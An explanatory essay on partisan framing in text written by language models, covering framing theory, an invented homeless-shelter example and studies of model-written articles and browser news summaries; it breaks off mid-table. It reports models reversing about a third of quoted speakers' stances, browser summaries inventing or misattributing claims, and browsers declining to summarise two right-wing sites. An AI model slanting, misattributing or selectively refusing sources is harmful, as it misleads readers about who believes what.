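# Partisan framing of social issues by language models and its effect on readers

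## How a text can favour one side without stating anything false

A text can be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with a better opinion of one party than another, because its writer has to choose what to mention, in which words and in what order. Researchers in communication and political science call this framing, and they had studied it in newspapers, television and opinion polls for decades before language models began to write news. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write and summarise news stories and to answer questions about politics. Much of the worry about these uses concerns errors and invented facts rather than framing.

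In a widely used definition from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the moral judgment, and US support for the other side the remedy. A single sentence can promote several of these, though many sentences promote none.

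What a writer leaves out matters as much as what the writer includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American reporters covered a disagreement over whether to go to war with Iraq immediately or to try sanctions first and probably go to war later. Almost nobody in the American elite argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so reporters did not treat it as news. Even a reporter who quoted both camps fairly was still working within a single frame. Entman concluded that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant reading of events, and that scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not give a second interpretation equal prominence.

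Partisan framing is framing that favours the position of one political party or camp. Slant is the direction and strength of a text's partisan framing, as scored by a stated method. The same text can therefore have a different slant under different methods. Perceived slant is the slant readers report seeing.

### Two kinds of frame

Druckman (2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*. A writer uses an equivalence frame when choosing between two wordings of the same quantity, such as 95% employment or 5% unemployment, and an emphasis frame when stressing one consideration instead of another.

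The standard example of equivalence framing is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Program A saves 200 people for certain. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose A. Another group read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program A, 400 people die. Under Program B, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Of this group, 78% chose B.

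The wording of this problem produces one of the largest framing effects on record. Party labels, which give people something besides the wording to go on, weaken it considerably. Druckman gave students the same problem and found the usual gap: 68% took the certain option in the "saved" version and 24% in the "die" version. Other students saw the certain option labelled with their own party's name and the gamble with the opposing party's. Among them, 74% took the certain option in the "saved" version and 59% in the "die" version, which reduced the gap from 44 points to 15.

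Political news mostly frames issues by emphasizing some considerations over others. Druckman cites an experiment by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault in which people tended to support more government spending on the poor when the question stressed giving poor people a chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question stressed higher taxes. There is no good reason to prefer a program when it is described as saving 200 of 600 people and reject it when it is described as leaving 400 to die, since the outcome is the same. But opportunity and taxes are different considerations, and both are real, so a person who turns against a spending plan after a reminder about taxes may simply have thought of something relevant. Complaints about emphasis are hard to settle because the dispute is over which true things deserved the space, and a fact-checker has nothing to correct.

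### The Klan rally experiments

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports the classic experiment on emphasis frames in news. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a rally by the American white-supremacist organisation the Ku Klux Klan. One story presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Those who saw the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, using a simulated electronic news service instead of a broadcast, gave the same result.

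Nelson and colleagues also found that the story people had seen changed how important they thought public order was, while free speech and public order came to mind about equally easily whichever story they had seen. This is evidence against the theory that a frame works by making an idea come to mind more easily, almost without the reader noticing. It also separates framing from ordinary persuasion. A persuasive article about a new housing development convinces readers that it will hurt the local economy, whereas a framed article convinces them that the economy is the thing to think about, whatever effect they expect the development to have on it.

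Druckman (2001), in *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, repeated the news-service experiment with students but also varied the source of the article. Each of 70 students read about a Klan request to rally at San Diego State University. One version of the article emphasised free speech and carried a picture of the US Constitution, while the other emphasised public safety and carried a picture of police breaking up a rally. The students read the article on a copy of either the *New York Times* website or the site of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid that other students had rated as untrustworthy. They then marked on a seven-point scale whether the university should allow the rally. Among the 36 *Times* readers, the free-speech group was clearly more tolerant of the rally than the public-safety group, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in fifty. Among the 34 *Enquirer*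 readers, the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

To compare results like these across studies with different scales, researchers use an effect size, most often Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of about 1.8, a d of 0.2 is a shift of roughly a third of a point. If you drew one reader at random from each group, the reader from the group with the higher average would score higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

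Druckman's figures for the Klan articles convert to a d of about 0.7 for the *Times* and close to zero for the *Enquirer*. With only 18 students in each *Times* group, the true effect there could be anything from slight to very large. A larger experiment in the same paper suggests a more modest effect. In it, 210 students read a statement about federal aid to the poor that stressed either humanitarian need or government spending. The statement was attributed to either Colin Powell, the respected former general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. The difference between the two frames was a d of about 0.4 for Powell and 0.1 for Springer. The effect of framing therefore depends heavily on the source, so readers' trust in a chatbot should affect how far its framing can move them.

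Druckman also had a control group read a description of the proposals with no frame and no speaker. None of the four framed groups differed significantly from it, but the control group had only 29 people, so this is weak evidence that the frames had no effect. The result does show why the choice of comparison matters. Comparing two opposed frames tends to produce a bigger measured effect than comparing one frame with neutral text, and news readers usually see only one version.

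### One decision, three reports

Suppose a city council votes 6–3 to open a 120-bed homeless shelter in a former warehouse. The shelter will cost $4.8 million a year. At the last count, 410 people were sleeping outdoors in the city, and nine died outdoors last winter. The warehouse is 300 metres from a primary school, and 212 residents have signed a petition against the plan. Police calls near the city's existing shelter rose 18% in its first year and returned to their earlier level in the second. These details are invented, and all three reports below are faithful to them.

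A left-leaning version:

> Nine people died on the city's streets last winter. On Tuesday the council voted 6–3 to offer a safe bed, at about $110 a night, to 120 of the 410 residents who sleep outdoors. "This will save lives," said a nurse who treats patients on the street. Some neighbours objected.

A right-leaning version:

> A warehouse 300 metres from a primary school will become a homeless shelter after the council overrode the objections of 212 residents on Tuesday. The 120-bed facility will cost taxpayers $40,000 a bed every year. Police calls around the city's existing shelter rose 18% in its first year. "My kids walk past that building," said a father who lives opposite.

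A plain version:

> The council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to open a 120-bed homeless shelter in a former warehouse, at a cost of $4.8 million a year. The city's last count found 410 people sleeping outdoors, and nine died outdoors last winter. The site is 300 metres from a primary school, and 212 residents signed a petition against it. Police calls near the existing shelter rose 18% in its first year and returned to their earlier level in the second.

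| Choice | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "residents", "a safe bed" | "facility", "taxpayers", "overrode" | "people sleeping outdoors" |
| Price | $110 a night for each bed | $40,000 a year for each bed | $4.8 million a year |
| Order | opens with the deaths | opens with the school | opens with the vote |
| Source | a street nurse | a father who lives opposite | nobody quoted |
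| Omission | the school, the police calls, the size of the petition | the deaths, the 410 people outdoors, the second-year police figure | the nurse and the father |

The price is an equivalence frame, since $110 a night and $40,000 a year are the same sum. Nearly all the other differences between the reports are differences of emphasis. In Entman's terms, the left-leaning report presents deaths as the problem, a lack of beds as the cause and the shelter as the remedy. The right-leaning report presents the shelter as the problem and the council as the cause, and it suggests another site or no site at all as the remedy. The most effective single choice may be leaving out the second-year figure. "Rose 18% in its first year" is true, but it gives an impression that the full record would not support.

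The plain version also has a frame. It treats homelessness as a problem that a city addresses by providing beds, and it leaves out rents and drug treatment, either of which one side or the other might consider the real subject. A writer can remove loaded words fairly easily, but still has to choose what the story is about.

### Where slant enters a model's text

When a language model writes the report, the same choices get made at several points, by different people and sometimes by nobody in particular.

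A model learns first from its training data, mostly text by human writers. If that text discusses shelters more often in the nurse's terms than in the father's, the model will tend to do the same. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards the kind these raters prefer. The raters' tastes and guidelines therefore shape what the model treats as a fair or helpful answer. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, compared 43 models and found that a model's size and whether it was openly released did little to predict its political answers. They inferred by elimination that developers' choices in this later training, and the institutions around them, matter more, but they did not vary the training themselves.

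Other sources of slant arise only when the model is in use. A company gives its model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's messages, and one line in it about tone or trusted outlets can affect every answer. If the chatbot searches the web, it bases its answer on the pages it retrieves and can repeat their emphasis. The user's wording also matters. "Why is the council ignoring parents?" can lead to a different summary from "What did the council decide?", and earlier messages or stored notes about the user can have the same effect.

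Latent bias is slant that a model shows by default, while prompted bias is slant that it shows because it was instructed to. An experimenter who writes the instructions can easily distinguish the two. Members of the public usually can't see the system prompt, so they can't tell whether a company instructed the model to slant its answers.

### Four ways of measuring it

The quickest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a questionnaire. Peng and colleagues took questions from the American National Election Studies and the Pew Research Center, two long-running sources of opinion surveys. One question asked whether the model would favour or oppose using the US military to stop people from crossing the border illegally, and the model had to pick one of five answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Most of the 43 models, released between April 2023 and September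 2024, came out left or centre-left. A questionnaire is cheap and easy to repeat, and researchers can compare the model's answers with those of human respondents. But hardly anyone uses a chatbot this way, the format forces a choice that the model might otherwise avoid, and the answers have poorly predicted the slant of articles the same model writes.

Researchers can instead score the text that models produce. Human scorers are slow and expensive, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that does the scoring. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) used a jury of three GPT models to decide whether one-sentence summaries of BBC articles were framed. The summaries came from 27 models, most of them now old, and from human writers. Larger general-purpose models framed more often than the humans did, and political news had the highest rates of framing.

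The only verdicts were "framed" and "not framed", however, so they cannot show which party gained. Some also look doubtful. In one pair about tagging basking sharks off Scotland, the model judge labelled the human summary "not framed", although it speaks of "valuable insights". It labelled GPT-3's flat sentence reporting that several sharks had been tagged "framed", because the sentence made tagging sound dangerous for the sharks. I would reverse these labels, and many editors might too. A model judge can apply the same standard to thousands of texts, but this is useful only if the standard is right, and checking that requires human readers.

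Researchers can also ask readers to judge slant. In a comparison study, people read two or more versions of a text, or answers from several models, and say which way each one leans. This measures perceived slant, which affects whether readers complain about a news organisation and whether they trust it. But readers' own politics can affect their judgments. Partisans tend to see neutral coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the 1985 study that named the effect, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli viewers thought it was slanted against Israel, and pro-Arab viewers thought it was slanted in Israel's favour.

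Each side would probably also see the plain shelter report as slanted against it. A supporter of the shelter may see the police figures as a smear, and an opponent may see the nine deaths as a play for sympathy. A complaint from one side is therefore poor evidence of slant, and researchers need ratings from both. Even when the two sides agree, their ratings show only how the text looks to them, not whether it changed anyone's mind. A frame might change minds more easily when nobody notices it.

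Only an experiment on opinion directly tests whether a text's framing changes readers' views. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions and then ask what they think about the issue, as in the Klan studies. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the text. But the usual experiment involves one text and a questionnaire a few minutes later, while people outside the laboratory read many sources, argue with friends and forget. The average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Druckman describes an experiment by Kimberly Gross with articles about the 1992 Los Angeles riots, in which one version blamed the rioters as individuals. Readers with little racial prejudice rejected that frame, and their views on race and welfare became more liberal.

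## News articles and headlines written by language models

A model's answers to political questions are a poor guide to the news stories it writes. Much of the evidence comes from *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025), which gave seven models both tasks. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and five open models from Mistral, Alibaba (the Qwen series) and DeepSeek. None is newer than early 2025, so all are well behind the models people use now.

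### Articles built from ten opinions

In the first task, the models were given pairs of statements on 31 political topics, mostly American ones such as gun control and net neutrality. One statement in each pair leaned left and the other right. The model had to pick the one it agreed with, found more persuasive or would vote for. Each model made 1,116 choices, and GPT-4o picked the left-leaning statement 98% of the time.

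In the second task, the same models wrote news articles. For each topic, a model received ten short opinions written like interview remarks and attributed to invented names. A typical one reads "I strongly oppose abortion and support strict legal limits to protect life." Yoo and Shin varied the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning opinions (1:9, 3:7, 5:5, 7:3 and 9:1) and used both a blunt and a more indirect version of the opinions. Each model wrote five articles for each combination, or 1,550 articles, for a total of 10,850 across all models.

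GPT-4o then served as the model judge. It scored each article by adding three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{headline} + \text{quotations} + \text{narrative}$$

A headline scores −2 if it leans left, 0 if it is neutral and +2 if it leans right, and the overall narrative is scored the same way. Each person quoted adds −1 or +1 if the article keeps their original view. If the article reverses that view, the person adds −3 or +3, in the direction of the new view. The article is classed as left-leaning if the total is below zero, right-leaning if it is above zero, and neutral only if it is exactly zero.

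| Model | Left statement chosen | Articles left-leaning | Articles right-leaning | Articles neutral when opinions were split 5:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 51% | 37% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49% | 47% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 49% | 46% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 49% | 46% | 9.7% |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 51% | 45% | 8.1% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 48% | 41% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 95% | 62% | 35% | 6.5% |

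GPT-4o had the strongest left preference in the forced choice, yet its articles split almost evenly between left and right. Mistral Small had no preference in the forced choice and wrote a slightly larger share of left-leaning articles than GPT-4o did.

Part of this gap comes from the design. A forced choice records the direction of a preference but not its strength, so a mild but consistent preference can produce 98% as easily as a strong one. The articles drew on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning opinions across the five mixtures, so a model that simply followed the majority each time would write about as many articles on one side as on the other.

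Yoo and Shin compared how often a model wrote a left-leaning article when left-leaning opinions were in the minority in its source material with how often it wrote a right-leaning article when right-leaning opinions were. The two rates were within a point of each other for GPT-4o, but the first was 25 points higher for the DeepSeek model and 16 points higher for GPT-3.5. So a strong preference on a questionnaire can nearly disappear when a model has source material to follow, though in some models much of it remains.

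### Why so few articles came out neutral

Even when the ten opinions were evenly split, only 11% of articles on average were neutral. Yoo and Shin conclude that balanced input is not enough to produce neutral news, but their instructions to the model greatly weaken this result. The main text describes the model's role as a journalist "not obligated to maintain neutrality". The full prompt, printed in an appendix, goes further and tells the model that it does not strive for neutral coverage, that it holds a personal stance, and that it aims for "engaging, persuasive, or even polarizing articles that reflect your own political bias". A neutral article would have gone against these instructions, so the presence of slant is prompted bias in the terms used here, and only its direction can be evidence of latent bias.

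Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt did not cause the slant, because every model's articles departed from an equal three-way split between left, neutral and right. But a prompt that discouraged neutral articles would produce the same departure, and GPT-4o's totals (766 left, 51 neutral, 733 right) depart from equal thirds almost entirely because so few articles are neutral. The differences between models are better evidence for their claim, since all seven received the same prompt and the DeepSeek model still leaned further left than the rest.

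The scoring rule also lowers the number of articles counted as neutral. An article with a neutral headline and narrative that quotes two people from the left and one from the right scores −1, so it counts as left-leaning. No article that quotes an odd number of people can score zero and count as neutral, because each quotation contributes an odd number and the headline and narrative contribute even ones. The figures of 6.5% to 23.9% therefore can't be read as the share of articles that an editor would call balanced.

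Two people scored 150 of the articles to check GPT-4o's scoring, and they agreed with it almost perfectly. However, all 150 were about immigration and written by Qwen2.5-72B, so the check provides little evidence about the other 30 topics or about whether GPT-4o scored its own articles fairly. According to the published scoring prompt, the judge is also given a human annotation of each article's political bias, but the paper doesn't explain where these labels came from. If GPT-4o had these labels during the check, the near-perfect agreement would be very weak evidence that its scoring is accurate.

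### Reversed quotations

Most alarmingly, each of the seven models reversed the stance of between 33% and 38% of quotations, so that a speaker from one side appeared in the article arguing for the other. In Yoo and Shin's example article, a speaker named Hannah holds a right-leaning opinion in the original list but supports left-leaning policies in the finished story.

Unlike framing, a reversed quotation is false. It misstates who believes what, and a fact-checker with the original list could correct it. Yoo and Shin stress that the models reversed quotations even though the prompt required exact quotations to be verbatim and paraphrases to be marked. But the same prompt also allowed the models to "rewrite statements to fit your stance", so its instructions conflicted.

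There is a further reason for caution. Suppose that nobody distorted anything on purpose, and that the link between names and opinions simply got scrambled. If a share *p* of the ten opinions leans left, then attaching opinions to names at random gives

$$\text{expected share reversed} = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 18% for the 1:9 and 9:1 mixtures, 42% for 3:7 and 7:3, and 50% for 5:5. If every mixture supplied equally many quotations, the average would be 34%. Five of the seven models had reversal rates within one percentage point of that average. The match could be a coincidence, but careless attribution by the models, or an error in the study's matching of names to opinions, would produce about the same rate as deliberate distortion. The human check might not catch such an error, since the human scorers presumably worked from the same list.

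Scrambling would turn right-leaning speakers left about as often as it turned left-leaning speakers right, so it cannot explain a consistent direction. GPT-4o's reversals were close to even, with 52% running from right to left. For the DeepSeek model, 67% of 1,275 reversals ran from right to left, far more than chance would produce. This is the firmest evidence of latent bias in the quotations. Scrambling could also affect the article scores, because reversed quotations carry the largest weights, so some of the even split in GPT-4o's articles could be noise.

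A newsroom would not want to publish a misattributed quotation, whatever its cause. Such errors are among the easier ones to catch, because software can compare each quotation with the source text.

### Other evidence on preferences and written text

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven small open models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 topics. Each model then chose the one it preferred from its own two articles, without labels showing which was which. All seven chose the Democratic article more often, from 52% of the time for a Cohere model to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The study measured which of two finished articles a model prefers, so it doesn't show how a model would slant a single article when a newsroom asks for one without naming a side.

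In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving each post's meaning. The models still shifted the posts' stance, often in the same direction as one another. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, made posts about feminism more favourable to feminism.

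Across models and topics, the opinion a model expressed when asked directly had a correlation of 0.41 with the shift it introduced into users' posts, so it accounted for about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but made users' posts less favourable. So the gap in the older models isn't just a product of Yoo and Shin's unusual prompt.

An earlier study used a better baseline than either. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, took 2,100 published news articles with summaries by journalists and had nine models write a new article from each summary. Some prompts asked for a left-wing or right-wing article, but one simply asked for a news article. For each generated article, the researchers then measured

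$$\text{shift} = \text{slant of generated article} - \text{slant of human original}$$

with the same scoring method for both. If the method tends to see everything as slightly left-leaning, the subtraction removes most of that error. Models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias, while versions of the models without that training behaved quite differently. This fits the inference by Peng and colleagues that developers' later training matters more than size. The correction is imperfect, though, because language models acting as judges rated their own articles differently from other texts. The models in this study, which include GPT-2 and GPT-4, are also older than Yoo and Shin's.

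### One-sentence summaries of BBC stories

Pastorino and Moosavi also used human writing as the baseline, comparing one-sentence summaries by 27 models with the BBC's own. The original version of the paper relied on three GPT models to judge whether summaries were framed, a weakness that the revised version of May 2026 addresses. An expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries by hand and consulted a second expert on the uncertain ones. The experts found framing in 78% of the summaries that the GPT models had labelled "framed" and in 16% of those labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi then calculated a corrected framing rate by counting each "framed" label from the GPT models as 0.778 and each "not framed" label as 0.163, and taking the average.

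On this corrected scale, the BBC's writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. Nearly all the larger models had a higher rate than the human writers on politics, and many did on health and science. Smaller models often framed stories less often than the human writers, partly because their summaries were too poor to frame anything.

The correction assumes that the model judges make the same mistakes on every writer's text. All 320 checked summaries came from models, so the adjustment for the BBC's own sentences is a guess. If the judges are less likely to label polished journalism as framed than machine text with the same amount of framing, some of the measured difference between humans and models comes from the judges' errors.

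The result about fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, is probably more reliable. Models fine-tuned on these BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without fine-tuning. Large models framed more overall, but within families of related models the larger ones framed slightly less, so the training seems to matter more than the size. This suggests that fine-tuning a model on examples of a news organisation's house style could lower its framing rate, though the model would also learn whatever frames that style contains.

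A text can count as "framed" without favouring any party, as in the basking shark example. In the revised paper's main example, the BBC reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model wrote about a "growing scandal" over meat products. The word "scandal" adds a judgment but doesn't obviously favour any party.

Not knowing the direction of the framing is a more serious problem in political news. The left-leaning and right-leaning reports on the homeless shelter would both count as "framed". A model that framed 60% of political stories might favour the left in all of them, favour each side in half, or just make politics sound more dramatic. Text with a high framing rate could even be less partisan than the original. Browsers' summaries of partisan articles, covered in the next section, are mostly milder than the articles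 themselves.

### Ordinary writing requests on 212 issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) uses more typical requests than one for a polarizing article based on ten interviews, which hardly anyone asks a chatbot to write. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about" followed by a blank, from 1.77 million messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Each issue had a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining the issues, versions and templates gives 2.49 million prompts, of which the researchers ran 636,000 on ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3.

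A model judge rated each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. On a sample that people had also labelled, it almost never rated a pro response as con or a con response as pro. Röttger and colleagues said a model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral version received the same rating.

Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and 111 of those stances were for or against rather than neutral. Some of these stances are appropriate, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies such as fascism. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote almost entirely in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which American voters disagree. The ten models were very similar. They differed most on Chinese politics,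 where models from the two Chinese developers were less critical of the government.

The models mostly wrote what users asked for. GPT-4o-mini took the requested side on 167 issues when asked for a positive text and on 197 when asked for a negative one, though it often added a point for the other side. The more positive the models were about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a wholly negative text from them.

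To test for partisan bias, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 issues with votes by self-identified Democrats and Republicans on a political quiz website. They scored the models' stances and the votes on a scale from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour). On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 away from Republican voters, and they were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On some issues, the models were more one-sided than either party. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, while the models wrote against it by a wide margin. Twenty issues and a self-selected group of quiz-takers are weak evidence for a general claim about American politics, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge.

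The wording of the neutral prompts is a bigger worry. A request for a blog about "helping the homeless" already describes the subject as help, so a favourable answer hardly shows a party preference. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) used two 2026 models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, to test how much this matters. Chalkidis wrote template prompts on six topics in the style of IssueBench and compared them with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written to resemble real users' messages. Human raters found Claude's prompts about as realistic as real ones.

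In response to neutral writing requests about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini leaned towards urgent action by 1.56 with the templates and 0.06 with the realistic prompts, on a scale that runs to 2 in each direction. On immigration, the lean was 0.46 with the templates and zero with the realistic prompts. Across all six topics, and including requests for information and opinions, the average distance from neutral fell from 0.48 to 0.07 with the realistic prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for most of this difference, while the two kinds of prompt gave similar results on AI adoption. The realistic prompts may understate the lean, because Chalkidis asked for neutral ones that sounded even-handed, which invites balanced answers.

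So on some issues IssueBench probably overstates the latent bias of the models it tested, though loaded wording can't easily explain a result like the one on the death penalty. Its templates cover essays, stories and song lyrics as well as articles, so its figures don't measure news writing in particular. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), which adapts IssueBench to Sweden's 2026 election, is the nearest thing to a replication on current models. It found no clear party preference in any of six models.

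## News summaries produced by web browsers

When a reader presses the summary button in a web browser, a language model summarises a news organisation's article using instructions set by the browser's maker rather than the reader. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested this feature in Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity. They compared 41,331 summaries with the 13,777 original articles. The summaries were mostly accurate and often milder than the articles, but Edge toned down right-leaning articles far more often than left-leaning ones.

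### The sample and the scoring

Xia and colleagues chose 15 outlets that cover American politics and sorted them by leaning, using scores from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The left-leaning outlets were MSNBC, the *New York Times*, CNN, NBC News and the *Guardian*. The centrist ones were the Associated Press, Reuters, *The Hill*, *Forbes* and CBS News, and the right-leaning ones were *Reason*, *The Free Press*, the *Wall Street Journal*, One America News Network (OANN) and Fox News. The researchers took 1,000 articles with political headlines from each outlet, published from January 2024 to June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened every article in each of the three browsers, triggered the built-in summary and saved the result, starting a fresh conversation each time. The final sample contains only articles that all three browsers summarised.

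Xia and colleagues also considered two more right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. The reason is unclear. Comet, for example, attributed its refusals to the user's or organisation's settings. The audit therefore can't show how the browsers would summarise such sites, and its percentages leave out the refusals, which are also a difference in treatment.

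The audit rated the political slant of each text from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). It also rated the text's stance towards Democrats and its stance towards Republicans, each as −1 (hostile), 0 (neutral) or +1 (favourable). A browser "toned down" an article if the summary's score was closer to zero than the article's, for example moderately right instead of far right.

Xia and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model judge and instructed it to score the writer's own framing, not the politics of anyone the writer quotes or describes. To check its scores, two people labelled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 gave the same score as one of them 80% of the time on slant, 92% on stance towards Democrats and 82% on stance towards Republicans. The two people agreed with each other about as often (79%, 93% and 86%).

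These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the texts are neutral. Judging by GPT-5.2's own scores for the full sample, a judge that always answered "neutral" would be right about slant roughly two-thirds of the time. On a stricter measure, an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, GPT-5.2 reached only 0.47 for slant. Most of its errors confused neighbouring points on the slant scale, but confusing 0 with 1 changes whether an article counts as slanted.

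Random errors also inflate the rate of toning down. If GPT-5.2 wrongly scores a neutral article as right-leaning and then correctly scores its summary as neutral, the browser appears to have removed slant that was never there. The overall share of neutral texts is a more reliable measure, since such errors should affect articles and summaries about equally.

### How much the summaries changed

Averaged over Edge, Chrome and Comet, about 31% of slanted articles had a summary with less slant (28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones). The rest mostly kept their slant. Of the original articles, 61% were neutral, compared with 75% of Edge's summaries, 68% of Chrome's and 63% of Comet's. Comet's share rose so little because it added slant to many neutral articles while toning down about a fifth of slanted ones.

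Xia and colleagues report that 94.7% of neutral articles kept a neutral summary, so only 5.3% gained a slant in one direction or the other. They also report that 2.6% gained a slant, but this seems to be the average of the leftward and rightward rates.

OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 checked the summaries for accuracy, comparing each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that GPT-5.5 could not verify from the article. Edge's summaries had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome's had the lowest, at 76.6%. The rates hardly differed between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. People who checked 880 of the sentences reached the same verdict as GPT-5.5 on 94% of them.

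Xia and colleagues describe most of the errors as minor, and only about 1% of the sentences they checked by hand were outright inventions. But readers see whole summaries, and only 12% of Chrome's, 25% of Edge's and 42% of Comet's had no unsupported sentences. In the hand-checked sample, 9 of 90 summaries contained at least one invented claim. The most common error was misattribution, such as merging "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". This error is similar to, but milder than, the reversed quotations in articles that models write from scratch, and in political news it can attribute one side's words to the other.

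### Uneven treatment of the two sides

The table shows the percentage of each kind of article that each browser toned down. The first two rows use the score for slant, and the others use the scores for stance towards a party.

| Kind of article | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% |
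| Hostile to Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |

On average, the browsers toned down 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that attacked them. For Democrats, the two rates were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why, and they suggest two reasons. Writers often praise a party through selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily drops, while criticism tends to be the substance of an article. Hostility to Republicans is also usually an article's only theme, whereas hostility to Democrats is often a side theme in an article that favours Republicans. In the full sample, 27% of the anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of the anti-Republican ones were also pro-Democratic.

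The point about praise can't explain the results by itself, because it should apply to both parties, yet the browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats at nearly the same rate. The point about side themes helps by giving a reason why criticism of Democrats would be unusually easy to lose. Together, the two points fit Chrome and Comet fairly well. In both browsers, criticism of Republicans survived more often than the other three kinds of partisan content, which survived at similar rates. With only five articles of each kind, though, I would treat this as a plausible guess.

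Edge toned down 53% of the right-leaning articles, while Comet toned down 19%. All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the way the articles were written can't explain this gap. A general tendency to tone articles down doesn't explain it either, since Edge's rate for left-leaning articles was only four percentage points above Chrome's. More of the right-leaning articles were extreme (199 of 2,477 scored +2, while 15 of 2,919 left-leaning articles scored −2), which left more room to tone them down. But even if Edge toned down all 199, it must also have toned down about 49% of the moderate right-leaning articles.

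Edge usually opened with a promise of a "clear, concise summary", but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may have a bias towards toning down pro-Republican content more strongly, and the difference in wording may be a sign of this. The cause could be latent bias in the model, or an instruction about neutrality in Microsoft's system prompt that the model applies unevenly.

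The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning articles also varied in size and direction by topic. On immigration, the browsers toned down 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones.

Higher rates for pro-Republican articles did not leave Republicans with worse coverage overall. The sample had 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and only 835 favourable to them, so even a low rate removed a lot of hostility. Averaging the stance scores over all the texts shows the net effect:

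| | Towards Democrats | Towards Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
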